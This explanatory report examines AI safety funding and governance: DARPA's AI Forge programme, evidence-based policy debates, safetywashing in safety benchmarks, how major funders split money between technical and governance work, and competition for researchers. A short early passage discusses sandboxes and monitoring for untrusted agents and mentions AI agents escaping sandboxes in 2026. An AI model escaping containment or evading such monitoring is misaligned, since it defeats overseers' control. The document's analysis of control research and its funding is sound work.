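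The first three research areas were interpretability, control and robustness against attack. Eight AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026. One problem is to build a sandbox, a restricted environment for running an AI agent, that contains the agent even if it cannot be trusted. Checking every action in advance would make the agent too slow to be useful. The guide therefore suggests requiring advance approval only for the riskiest actions and monitoring the others as the agent works, or checking a sample of them. After the escapes of 2026, commercial companies needed better sandboxes as much as armies did, so DARPA's point about neglect applies less to this problem than to the others.

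GovSignals' *About AI Forge* says that first-cycle projects could last up to 12 months and cost up to $1.5 million each. Universities should normally publish their results under open licences, so that any company can use them. This is a sensible use of public money, because companies have little incentive to invent methods that anyone can copy. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints a government announcement that lists the programme at $40 million. That would fund about 26 projects at the full $1.5 million if nothing went on administration.

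In August 2026, AI Forge's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. A second call followed, with proposals due on 6 November. It added a fourth area, assurance, which includes showing that a system remains trustworthy as conditions change. AI Forge is strong evidence that a government wants technical safety research, but its first months did not yet provide evidence that the government can obtain that research.

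The customer also influences the research. The guide concerns AI for fighting wars, including systems that must not leak secrets between classification levels. DARPA expects the research to help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Someone who worries mainly about unsafe military AI may welcome the sandbox but dislike what it is for.

### Whether rules should wait for evidence

Both programmes fund evidence that governments lack, but it may take years to arrive, and legislators have to make decisions in the meantime. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that policy should draw on scientific understanding and also speed up the production of evidence. Governments could do this by encouraging testing before release, requiring more disclosure and protecting good-faith outside researchers who look for faults.

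Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had criticized the slogan a few months earlier in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, after a previous round of such appeals. They value evidence but fear that a high standard of proof will make governments neglect some risks altogether. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study the risks. They list 15 ways to do this and argue that seven governments they examined, including those of China, the European Union and the United States, could do more.

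The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both recommend rules that produce evidence. These rules matter because companies hold most of the evidence and can choose what to publish, so the published evidence is not a random sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents cause ten serious accidents a year and that a legislature will act once it knows of three. If companies disclose one accident in ten, the legislature waits about three years. If a law requires reporting and companies report eight in ten, it waits four and a half months. Requiring evidence before making any rule is then self-defeating, because the legislature needs a rule to get the evidence.

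The papers disagree most about rules that restrict what companies can build. Suppose a safeguard costs the industry $1 billion a year and has a 5 percent chance of preventing a $50 billion disaster that year. Its expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so it is worth having. A government that insisted on proof that the disaster was more likely than not would reject it, and Casper and colleagues are right that this standard is too high. But someone has to estimate the 5 percent, and a government that accepted every alarming guess would soon impose many useless rules. Governments need evidence to tell good guesses from bad ones, which is the strongest point in favour of Bommasani and colleagues.

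Rules for gathering evidence have drawbacks. A regulator that collects details of every company's models is an attractive target for spies, and Reuel and colleagues warn that equipment for monitoring computer chips could also let governments watch people who use them legitimately. These drawbacks are usually minor compared with those of halting a training run. It therefore makes sense to require accident reports even when the evidence of danger is weak, and to require stronger evidence before stopping development, but not to wait for certainty when the harm could be irreversible.

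Governments have also tried to create shared evidence without making rules. After a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated experts to advise on a common review of AI risks. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the first findings of 75 experts, who disagreed about several questions. They concluded that developers could use various methods to assess and reduce risk, and that regulators could require them, but that all the methods had limitations. Such a review can stop governments from arguing about facts that experts agree on, but it can't answer questions that research hasn't settled.

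### Safety scores that excuse a release

A government that relies on technical evidence gives companies a reason to produce favourable evidence. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether AI safety tests measure anything separate from general ability. They used ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning to give each of dozens of models one score for general ability, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety tests. Many of the safety scores rose closely with general ability, including those on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. By contrast, more able models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

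"Safetywashing" means presenting progress in general ability as progress in safety. Suppose a company's new model scores 80 on a safety test, up from 60 for the old one, and the company advertises a large improvement. If other models of the same general ability score 78 without special safety work, the company's safety work contributed about 2 points. A regulator who granted faster approval because of the 20-point rise would mostly be rewarding the company for building a more powerful model.

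The other 18 points still have some value, because a doctor who uses a model is better off if it makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason. But a donor doesn't need to pay for an improvement that companies would have made anyway, and the increase in ability that makes a model more truthful may also make it better at hacking.

The confusion has lasted. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 300 sources, still presents TruthfulQA as a test of a "safety-critical" quality. The survey also finds a problem that Ren and colleagues were not looking for, which is that defences tuned against a fixed set of attacks often do worse against new attacks or ones that adapt to the defence. A model could therefore score well on a published list of attacks for reasons unrelated to general ability, and still be easy to break.

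A company may also use an honest result to justify releasing a model it would otherwise have kept back. Suppose a new filter really halves the chance that the model helps a terrorist. Releasing the model may still be worth the risk, but outsiders can't easily tell, because they would need to know what the company would have done without the filter. Research on risk compensation makes this a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show how common such decisions are. Regulators can reduce the temptation by judging the new model's remaining danger rather than the size of the improvement, and by having someone other than the developer choose the tests.

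### Rules that name a method

A law can also make technical work less useful by requiring a particular method too soon. Many governments are interested in watermarks, signals hidden in AI-generated text, images or sound that a suitable program can detect. Reuel and colleagues say it is unclear whether present methods do what policymakers want or will keep working as AI improves. If a law required a weak watermark, companies would have little reason to pay for a better one, and people might come to trust anything that lacked the mark, which would help forgers who could remove it.

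The weakness that Jiang and colleagues found creates a similar problem for certification. They want regulators to use evidence of robustness when certifying and buying systems. If the rules listed 50 attacks a model must withstand, developers would defend against those 50 and attackers would try others. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend testing with attacks that adapt to the defence, continuing to record successful attacks after release, and repairing the faults.

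Legislators can leave the testing method out of the statute. The EU's AI Act requires up-to-date testing without naming a test, and a technical body can revise its guidance faster than a parliament can amend a law. DARPA, for instance, plans to revise its list of research problems every six months. But wording as vague as the Act's lets a company claim that whatever it already does is up to date. Regulators need staff who know the latest research well enough to challenge that claim.

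## How funders have divided their money

Private donors have paid for much of the expertise that regulators need. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. In 2017 it had given $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. A single grant of this size can make funders appear to favour either governance or technical research for a year, so any estimate of the split between the two depends heavily on which grants it includes.

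### Grants up to 2023

The July 2026 dataset that counted papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback also lists grants with a named recipient and amount. By its count, funding for AI governance grew 46-fold between 2018 and 2023, from $0.4 million to $18.4 million. It was $1.5 million in 2020, $3.6 million in 2021 and $10.3 million in 2022. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, so governance received 43 percent of the combined funding that year.

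These figures are only a rough guide. One person collected them and covered recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, which exaggerates the growth. The figures also leave out donors' annual totals, to avoid double-counting. Open Philanthropy's total for technical safety in 2021 was $81.7 million, more than three times the itemised figure for the whole field in 2023. Field-building (recruiting and training people, and supporting the groups that do so) is a separate category, and the largest.

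The comparison depends heavily on whether the CSET grant is counted. The five governance figures add up to $34.2 million, less than CSET received from one donor. Spread evenly, its grant was worth $11 million a year, more than the dataset shows for all of governance in 2020, 2021 or 2022, so those figures can't include it. Adding $11 million to the 2023 figure would put governance at $29.4 million, ahead of technical safety, although some of that money should be excluded because CSET also studies technologies other than AI. Governance funding clearly grew from almost nothing to roughly the same scale as itemised technical grants, but the data can't show which was larger.

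### Coefficient Giving's largest grants

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, largely determines how the whole field's money is divided. In Manifund's list of AI safety funders, it accounts for $409 million of the about $566 million given in 2025, and for $1 billion of the roughly $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Many of these numbers are guesses, and the list counts some money twice when one funder gives through another.

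Coefficient Giving's own totals cover technical safety, security and field-building, and don't show governance separately. Those totals doubled from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The largest grants it names went mainly to technical research:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous alignment research
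- more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research
- $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts progress in AI
- $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Epoch's work is useful to both researchers and regulators. The other three grants total about $240 million, or 78 percent of the money for all four. But Coefficient chose which grants to mention, and most governance organisations could not spend $160 million. Technical research needs expensive computing power, and Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to ask for more. A laboratory that spends half its budget on computing employs half as many people per dollar as a policy institute that pays the same salaries and spends nothing on computing. Money is therefore probably divided less evenly than staff.

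### Estimating the governance share

Coefficient's governance spending can't be found by subtracting its technical total from its published AI grants, because the public list is incomplete and omits even the Resolution grant. Manifund found $324.3 million of 2025 grants on the public list of Coefficient's main AI fund, but Coefficient reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building alone, so subtraction would give a negative figure for governance.

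Classifying individual grants works better. An Open Philanthropy list from around early 2025 has 25 grants and gives amounts for 24, which total $27.9 million. The table classifies those 24 based on their titles and recipients.

| Kind of work | Grants | Amount | Share | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance research, training and general support | 6 | $11.2m | 40% | Oxford AI Governance Initiative, $5.4m |
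| Advocacy | 2 | $2.9m | 10% | Global Shield, $2.3m |
| Measuring AI and its effects, and technical AI governance | 7 | $9.2m | 33% | Epoch AI, $4.1m |
| Technical safety research and training | 8 | $4.2m | 15% | Timaeus, $1.6m |
| Unclear | 1 | $0.5m | 2% | Speculative Technologies, $0.5m |

On these figures, half the money went to governance and advocacy, or 83 percent if measurement also counts as governance. But the list contains none of the biggest technical grants of 2025. Redwood received $36.6 million that year, and adding that grant lowers the share for governance and advocacy from 50 percent to 22 percent. Also adding nearly $40 million for MATS, a fellowship that mostly trains technical researchers, lowers it to about 14 percent.

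In the sample, Coefficient regularly makes governance grants of up to a few million dollars. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI received four grants totaling $4.4 million between November 2024 and February 2025, according to Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's very large grants go mainly to technical research and training. The sample can't establish how Coefficient divides its money overall.

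A larger database may eventually give a better answer. According to *Announcing Trace*, Manifund's Trace database launched with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants, and users can break the money down by cause. But Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, which may be wrong, and that some totals are guesses. For one fund that gives to urgent projects, Trace lists an estimated total of $47 million but has individual records for only 9 percent of it.

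### What other funders support

The next table gives Manifund's estimates for six other large funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Defences against biological and computer attacks, safety of AI models, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advising large donors on where to give |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
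| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | International cooperation and safety work in Asia, governance in Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Reducing the risk of extinction, by technical and political means |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Academic research on making AI trustworthy |

Astralis is the clearest supporter of governance. Its named recipients include lawyers working on European AI rules and an institute concerned with long-term governance. Macroscopic also leans towards governance, since that is its only named AI programme, but its funding of up to $100 million also covers animal welfare and other causes. Schmidt Sciences is the clearest supporter of technical work. In 2025 it chose 27 academic projects to receive $10 million in total, and its 2026 calls for proposals covered trustworthy AI, interpretability and the safety of interacting systems.

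The OpenAI Foundation is hard to classify. It said in June 2026 that it was completing more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it had not published the recipients. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a grant that led to stricter regulation might reduce its wealth. Other donors therefore have some reason to support work that the foundation might avoid.

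#### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. He wants to restrict AI through certificates for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to fund constructive projects, including safety specifications and controls built into computer hardware. Most of the restrictions would need a law or an agreement, while engineers would first have to build the hardware controls and off-switches. In his list, governance and technical work are therefore largely parts of one programme.

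The Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate groups of evaluators for freedom and fairness in 2024, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026). The freedom evaluators look for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, and the fairness evaluators look for ways AI could help people who have little power. All the evaluators can consider any eligible application, and the fund does not divide its budget between technical safety research and work on governance and social legitimacy.

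For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $10 million to $20 million through its main track and $2 million to $4 million through each of its freedom and fairness tracks. Recommended grants came to $31.2 million in the freedom track, $13.5 million in the main track and $8 million in the fairness track, plus $10.4 million from a calculation that averaged evaluators' preferences. The freedom track accounted for about half of the total, though the fund had planned for about a seventh. This suggests that concern about who will control AI attracted far more money than the fund had expected. The share that went to governance is unclear, because a freedom grant could pay for either software or a campaign.

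The funders in these tables are also less independent of one another than they look. Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies most of Coefficient's money, contributed $29 million of the fund's $63.1 million in that round. He and Tallinn are backing another new grant programme, Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round.

#### Money for public acceptance

Funders who don't think of themselves as part of AI safety pay for some of the work most relevant to social legitimacy. Humanity AI, a joint initiative of several foundations, is giving $3 million to a project called AI Civics, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The project will first hold discussions in American libraries about how communities can have a say in how AI is created and used. The project is close to what Lazar and Nelson asked for, and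 it is not on Manifund's list.

Counting every grant of this kind as governance funding would overstate the governance total. Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports that the foundation gave more than $75 million in a single year to influence how people use AI and who benefits. Some of the money pays for farming advice and better forecasts in medical emergencies, which have little to do with whether people accept the authority of those who control AI.

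### The funders' reasons

Coefficient gives two main reasons for spending so much so soon. The first is that many experts now think AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years. The second is that the foundation expects other donors to bring a lot of new money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it wants to help them grow before that money arrives. Both reasons apply to policy institutes as much as to laboratories, so neither explains why the largest grants went to technical research.

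Muehlhauser's "sign uncertainty", which had already led Open Philanthropy to fund research into which goals were worth pursuing, is a better explanation for caution about governance, and especially about advocacy. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance fits this reasoning. It invited work in six areas:

- technical AI governance
- government policy
- rules for AI companies
- international governance
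- law
- strategic analysis.

In most of these areas it asked applicants to develop and check proposals. It also welcomed training programmes and general support for established organisations, but did not list lobbying or public campaigns among the examples.

Coefficient closed the request in January 2026. It said it would rather have its staff look for critical gaps than read applications, and that it still expected its governance giving to grow that year. It later hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. The closure is therefore poor evidence that Coefficient had lost interest in governance, but it did make funding harder to get for a new institute that no grantmaker already knew.

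Funders of policy work also worry about appearing to have conflicts of interest. Coefficient invests in some companies that work on AI and biosecurity, and by default gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, nor from governments or political parties active in AI policy. These conflicts matter less for technical work such as a mathematical proof, which is valid whoever paid for it, than for policy advice, which legislators can easily dismiss if the institute's sponsor stands to profit from it. Avoiding them makes it harder to raise money for governance, because some of the richest potential donors work for AI companies.

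The main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund wants to restrict AI, but the fund has found it hard to agree on how best to campaign for restrictions and which grants might do harm. In 2026 its administrators asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effect was disputed. The administrators also said they did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Their chief executive later admitted that the process had caused confusion and delay, and that some applications did not receive money that evaluators had recommended.

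### How charity law affects the split

American law makes it easier to give to research than to lobbying. Ordinary charities under section 501(c)(3) may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates at all. Many choose a lobbying limit set by a formula, which allows 20 percent of their first $500,000 of spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the $500,000 after that and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million a year. An institute that spends $2 million a year can therefore put $250,000 into lobbying. The limit covers only attempts to influence particular legislation, so it doesn't apply to a balanced study of a bill or a general warning about AI.

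A 501(c)(4) group is not subject to this limit, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. Since 2026, donors have been able to deduct only the part of their giving above 0.5 percent of their income, so the first $25,000 of this gift is not deductible. Deducting the other $975,000 at the maximum rate of 35 percent saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. A gift of $658,750 to a lobbying group would cost the donor the same amount.

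Lobbying is then the better choice only if each dollar does at least 1.52 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity. The private donor who guessed that policy money did three times as much good as research money would therefore choose lobbying. For smaller gifts, the tax difference can disappear. For example, someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction for giving to either.

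Institutions face stronger obstacles than individuals do in funding 501(c)(4) groups. A private foundation has to monitor how such a group spends its grant, and none of the money may go to partisan work. Many foundations avoid these requirements by giving only to charities. Most donor-advised funds, which hold money that donors have already set aside for charity, and most company matching schemes can't support 501(c)(4) groups. An individual's donation is therefore more valuable to a lobbying group than its size suggests, because few other funders can replace it.

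The law is only part of the explanation. One donor who follows the field closely points out that several advocacy groups are short of funds even though they are ordinary charities and could legally take foundation money. If the law were the main obstacle, advocacy groups with charitable status should have been doing much better than those without it. Coefficient can also support 501(c)(4) groups, and gave $3 million to one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in August 2024. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants close to policy.

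### Whether funders neglect advocacy

Critics who say that funders neglect governance often compare what the AI industry and AI safety groups spend on lobbying. One writer, who wants donors to switch from research to advocacy, contrasts more than $100 million from the industry in 2025 with $310,000 from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which the writer calls the biggest 501(c)(4) group in AI safety.

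The two figures measure different things. The larger one appears to be the $105 million that eleven big technology companies spent on all their federal lobbying, including lobbying on tax, privacy and competition. The smaller one is the spending of a single group, the Action Fund. Under the tax code's formula, an ordinary charity with a budget of $3.2 million could legally have spent as much on lobbying. OpenAI, whose business is entirely AI, spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as the Action Fund.

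The ratio is different again for political campaign money. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has $125 million. Public First Action, which campaigns for safety laws, received $20 million from Anthropic, though it could not use the money in the midterm elections. On this comparison, the industry's opponents of regulation are ahead by about six to one, and they lead on every other comparison too. But much of the safety side's money came from an AI company, so the politics are not simply a contest between industry and safety groups.

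Supporters of AI regulation have sometimes won even when industry outspent them. New York and Illinois both passed AI safety laws. But California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024 after heavy lobbying, and a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips passed the Senate but died in negotiations after Nvidia lobbied against it. These cases suggest that more funding for advocacy could matter, but they don't show how much it would achieve.

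The same writer searched a list of 158 Coefficient grants from 2025 for the word "policy" and found only three grants for policy work. A reader named five more, each above $1 million, and the writer conceded that the search had been a poor method. Several of the grants it missed appear in the sample of 25 above. The claim that Coefficient hardly funds governance is therefore wrong, though the narrower claim that it gives little to groups that can lobby without limit is more plausible.

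#### The wrong kind of governance work

In 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a seven-part criticism of AI safety funders. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed. As evidence, he listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, some of them years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or presented to legislators. He argued that more research would only produce more unused proposals.

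Open Philanthropy had recently declined to fund his group, so he had a personal stake in the argument. But the grants in the sample are roughly consistent with his argument. Grants for other governance work totaled $11.2 million, nearly four times the $2.9 million for advocacy. Judging by their titles, both advocacy grants concerned global catastrophes in general, so only part of that money may have gone to AI.

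He blamed the grantmakers' backgrounds. Using public career profiles of people at five funders, he counted one person with definite experience of political advocacy as a full advocate, five possible cases as half an advocate each, and ten people with slight experience as 15 percent each, for a total of five. By a similar method he counted 19 researchers, or nearly four for each advocate. Counting the possible cases as full advocates, and not as part-researchers, would reduce the ratio to about two to one. The count also included jobs Longview had not yet filled.

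A shortage of political experience among grantmakers seems real on either count, but it may not be the reason they prefer research. Five years earlier, Muehlhauser had published a different reason, the risk of campaigning for a harmful policy. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* also lists Nate Soares, a leader of MIRI, as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Soares spent years in technical research and now wants governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI, so a research background doesn't necessarily prevent someone from favouring advocacy.

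Still, "sign uncertainty", or not knowing whether a policy would help or harm, is a weaker excuse for avoiding advocacy than it was in 2020. By 2023 Muehlhauser had twelve tentative goals, and some, such as compulsory reporting of accidents, are unlikely to do much harm. The next step for a goal like that is to draft a bill and persuade legislators to support it. There is still a good case for further research on more contested goals, such as a ban on training large models.

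His last complaint was that funders had no written standards for judging advocacy. He had once helped run grant competitions for housing homeless people, where a project could earn up to 8 points for providing the homes it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling residents in health insurance. Coefficient did list criteria in its governance request, including a plausible plan, a good record and sound judgement, but it did not weight them and said it would consider each application as a whole.

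A scoring system would be harder to design for AI policy, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a law prevented. It could also push advocates towards whatever is easy to count, such as meetings with officials. But a funder doesn't need to know whether a bill will reduce the risk from AI to judge whether a group has drafted a usable bill or persuaded a legislator to sponsor it. The director wanted to know how many bills his group should have been able to influence for $2 million, and said no funder had ever told him.

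## Whether governance work takes money, people or attention from technical research

If a funder had given the director's group its $2 million, the money might have come out of an alignment laboratory's grant, or it might have gone unspent for another year. Governance work can also take up the time of the people who approve grants, attract researchers who would otherwise have worked on alignment, or distract those who stay in alignment. A field can have plenty of money and still be short of people, so governance work may take one resource from technical research without taking another.

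### Money

Funding for both technical research and governance has grown a lot since 2018, but governance may still have displaced some technical funding, which might otherwise have grown even more. Suppose technical funding rises from $100 million to $200 million while governance funding rises from $10 million to $60 million. If technical funding would have reached $230 million without the growth in governance, technical research lost $30 million, or 60 cents for each dollar added to governance. If it would have reached $200 million anyway, technical research lost nothing, but the published totals would be the same.

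Looking at a single grantee can be even more misleading. Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood Research fell from $10.7 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023, while governance grants in the July 2026 dataset rose by nearly 80 percent. Redwood may have needed less because it had received $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund in July 2022, so the fall isn't necessarily a sign of displacement.

Whether governance grants take money from technical research depends partly on how a funder sets its budget. If it gives a fixed sum each year, every dollar for governance leaves one less for other work. In its call for governance proposals, Coefficient Giving instead set no maximum number of grants and intended to support anything promising enough to clear its general funding bar. It had taken a similar approach in its call for technical proposals, which closed in April 2025. It expected to spend about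 $40 million in five months, but had "substantially more" available if the applications were good enough. Under this rule, a good governance proposal does not take money from a good technical one unless funds become so short that the foundation raises the bar. This is fairly strong evidence that governance has taken little money from technical research at the largest funder, although it relies on the foundation's account of its own intentions.

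Some of the newer money would probably never have gone to alignment laboratories. The July 2026 dataset lists about $764 million of grants, of which about $309 million came from five public bodies in Britain, Canada, the United States and Australia. If ministers had never heard of AI safety, they would probably not have given that money to a private laboratory. Some of it pays for technical research, and governance work probably helped persuade them to spend it. In that case governance work brought money into technical research, but nobody can say how much, because the success of ChatGPT might have prompted governments to act anyway. Investors also put about $268 million into safety start-ups, but they expect a return, so policy institutes were not competing for that money.

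### Grantmakers' time

Coefficient Giving is shorter of staff than of money, so moving one grantmaker to governance could delay a lot of technical research. The senior grantmaker who wrote its May 2026 recruiting appeal estimated that a new colleague would make more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and thought more than $100 million was plausible. When the foundation fails to fill a post, it usually holds the money for another year. It often hires fewer people than it wanted, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

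Suppose the foundation moves one grantmaker from technical to governance grants and can't hire a replacement. The move then delays at least $30 million in technical grants by a year. Governance may gain much less than $30 million, because governance grants are usually smaller. The preferred size for first grants in the governance call was $200,000 to $2 million a year. If the grantmaker can investigate 15 of these at an average of $1 million, governance gains $15 million.

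Delaying funding does less harm than cancelling it. If a dollar does 80 percent as much good next year as it would now, delaying $30 million for a year is equivalent to losing $6 million. Someone who expects AI to transform society within two or three years would estimate a larger loss, since late research may then be useless. The loss also grows if the grantmaker never moves back, because another $30 million is delayed each year.

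The staff shortage has already affected governance applicants. Coefficient Giving warned them from the start that it might stop accepting proposals if it was short of staff, and in January 2026 it closed its call for governance proposals to free staff for other work. Those staff seem to have stayed largely in governance, so one kind of governance grantmaking displaced another.

#### Whether the shortage is real

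One reader of the recruiting appeal, who has worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that money had to go unspent. The reader named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could use an extra $10 million well. The fund hires evaluators for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded. The reader argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund is doing harm and ought to stop if the job is too difficult for temporary staff.

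The grantmaker gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- it may want donors other than Coefficient
- more money might do some good, but not enough to clear the foundation's bar
- its needs may have grown since its last grant, and staff cannot reassess every grantee every few months
- it may be waiting for staff to consider a larger grant.

Most of the new staff's time would in any case go to strategy and to starting organisations, which take longer than judging applications.

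Only the last two reasons concern a shortage of staff. The reply is convincing about new organisations, since a temporary evaluator could hardly create one in two months, but less so about the queue of existing ones, which the foundation could hire temporary evaluators to help clear. The $30 million delay in the example therefore depends on the foundation continuing to work roughly as it does now.

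That way of working has already changed. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the initial grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute took 12 days from the first conversation. The foundation also made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. These changes let each grantmaker move more money, so losing one can delay more of it. Two people recommended the grant of more than $70 million to Redwood, and moving either of them at the wrong moment could have delayed far more than $30 million.

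The senior grantmaker also said that generalist jobs often suit recent graduates, and that four people hired early in their careers had directed a large amount of grant money within 18 months. But the foundation can hire only a limited number of beginners before it needs experienced managers. Hiring more beginners would not quickly replace a senior technical grantmaker who moved to governance.

### Researchers and their time

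Money may matter less than people. Leaders in the field who wrote memos for a summit on existential risk in early 2026 broadly agreed that AI safety was limited by talent rather than funding.

According to an estimate published in 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The person who made that estimate had put the 2022 figures at 300 and 100. By these estimates, technical staff doubled in three years while non-technical staff grew fivefold.

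Whether governance work drew those 400 extra people away from technical research depends on what they would have done instead. If one in ten would have joined an alignment team, technical research lost 40 people, equal to about 7 percent of its present staff. If half would have, it lost 200, or a third.

A trend that the same person fitted in 2022 predicted 484 technical staff by 2025, but the new count found 620. Technical safety grew faster than predicted during the governance boom, which is some evidence against displacement, since displacement would lead us to expect slower growth. But the new count used updated data, so the earlier count may have missed some of the extra people.

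The counts are also rough. The list of technical groups includes one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. A researcher at a Berkeley centre listed with 10 technical staff thought the true figure was about 18. An employee of a Cambridge institute listed with 25 governance staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The count leaves out many academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation.

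#### How far skills overlap

The evidence on whether the same people could do either job is mostly anecdotal. One advocate of political engagement disputes the view that few people have the skills for both, having seen more and more people with technical backgrounds join advocacy groups and often do well on the right team. If this is typical, governance work can draw good researchers away from technical research and still make good use of their abilities. Another supporter of governance work complained that very few technical people would consider changing careers and that advanced training in governance was scarce.

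That supporter also reported that ML4Good, which ran technical training camps, was about to switch to governance. This would be a small but clear case of displacement, unless the technical students found places elsewhere. MIRI's change of course is a larger case, though its leaders no longer expected their technical work to succeed in time.

Advocacy could also grow by recruiting governance researchers. The director who criticised funders for neglecting advocacy counted about 203 full-time governance researchers in the United States and 56 advocates. If 70 of the researchers became advocates, there would be 133 researchers and 126 advocates, and alignment laboratories would not lose any staff.

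Technical AI governance is the part of governance that relies most on technical research, and it probably also competes most with that research for people. An engineer who designs a test for a regulator might well have designed one for an alignment laboratory instead, whereas a lawyer who drafts a licensing bill was unlikely to do technical research. Funding technical governance will therefore probably draw some people away from alignment, even if the tests they design later prove useful to alignment researchers.

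#### Attention

Governance work can also take up researchers' time without them changing jobs. If each of the 600 technical staff spent 5 percent of their working hours advising officials or answering public consultations, the field would lose the equivalent of 30 full-time researchers. Nobody has measured the actual percentage. Some of that time would also improve the research, for example by helping researchers learn which tests a regulator could use.

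Published work gives no sign that the field as a whole has lost interest in technical problems. In the July 2026 dataset, papers on the inner workings of AI models rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, while governance also grew quickly. The dataset records only about $1 million of grants for this technical research, so companies and universities must have paid for most of it. Their researchers can continue this work even if every private grantmaker prefers governance. But as with money, the growth doesn't show how many papers there would have been if governance had not grown.

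### What researchers say they would choose

If technical researchers themselves want governance to grow, they may regard some displacement as a fair price. Few surveys have asked them to choose.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through one online forum. Respondents generally disagreed with the statement "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment". They were most enthusiastic about testing models and studying their inner workings, and least enthusiastic about theory. Roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. But the published rankings compare only technical approaches with one another, so they don't show whether respondents who want governments to slow AI down would also want an alignment laboratory to pay for the campaign.

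*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which is based on interviews, reports that people were most excited about interpretability, governance research and tests that treat a model as a black box. People can easily be enthusiastic about both governance and technical work when neither takes resources from the other.

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, probably also from 2024, reports 50 usable answers from readers of a blog who had experience of AI alignment. They compared various goods by valuing each in terms of one additional technical researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. The median answer valued $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker at eight researchers, or $125,000 each. One of the goods was a modest improvement in American AI policy, from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes. Respondents valued this at about $8.1 million in the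 grantmaker's hands, or about 65 researchers.

A commenter who admitted to a bias in favour of policy found this figure implausibly low, given the American government's power over the leading laboratories. Another pointed out that the best AI think tanks ask for grants of $2 million to $5 million, so a grantmaker with $8 million might really improve policy that much. The cost of a researcher is just as uncertain. Someone who appears to work for MATS said that adding one person to a cohort costs $20,000 to $25,000, which would put the cost of 65 researchers at roughly $1.3 million to $1.6 million. But another commenter noted that other groups had already spent money on teaching those people before MATS accepted them.

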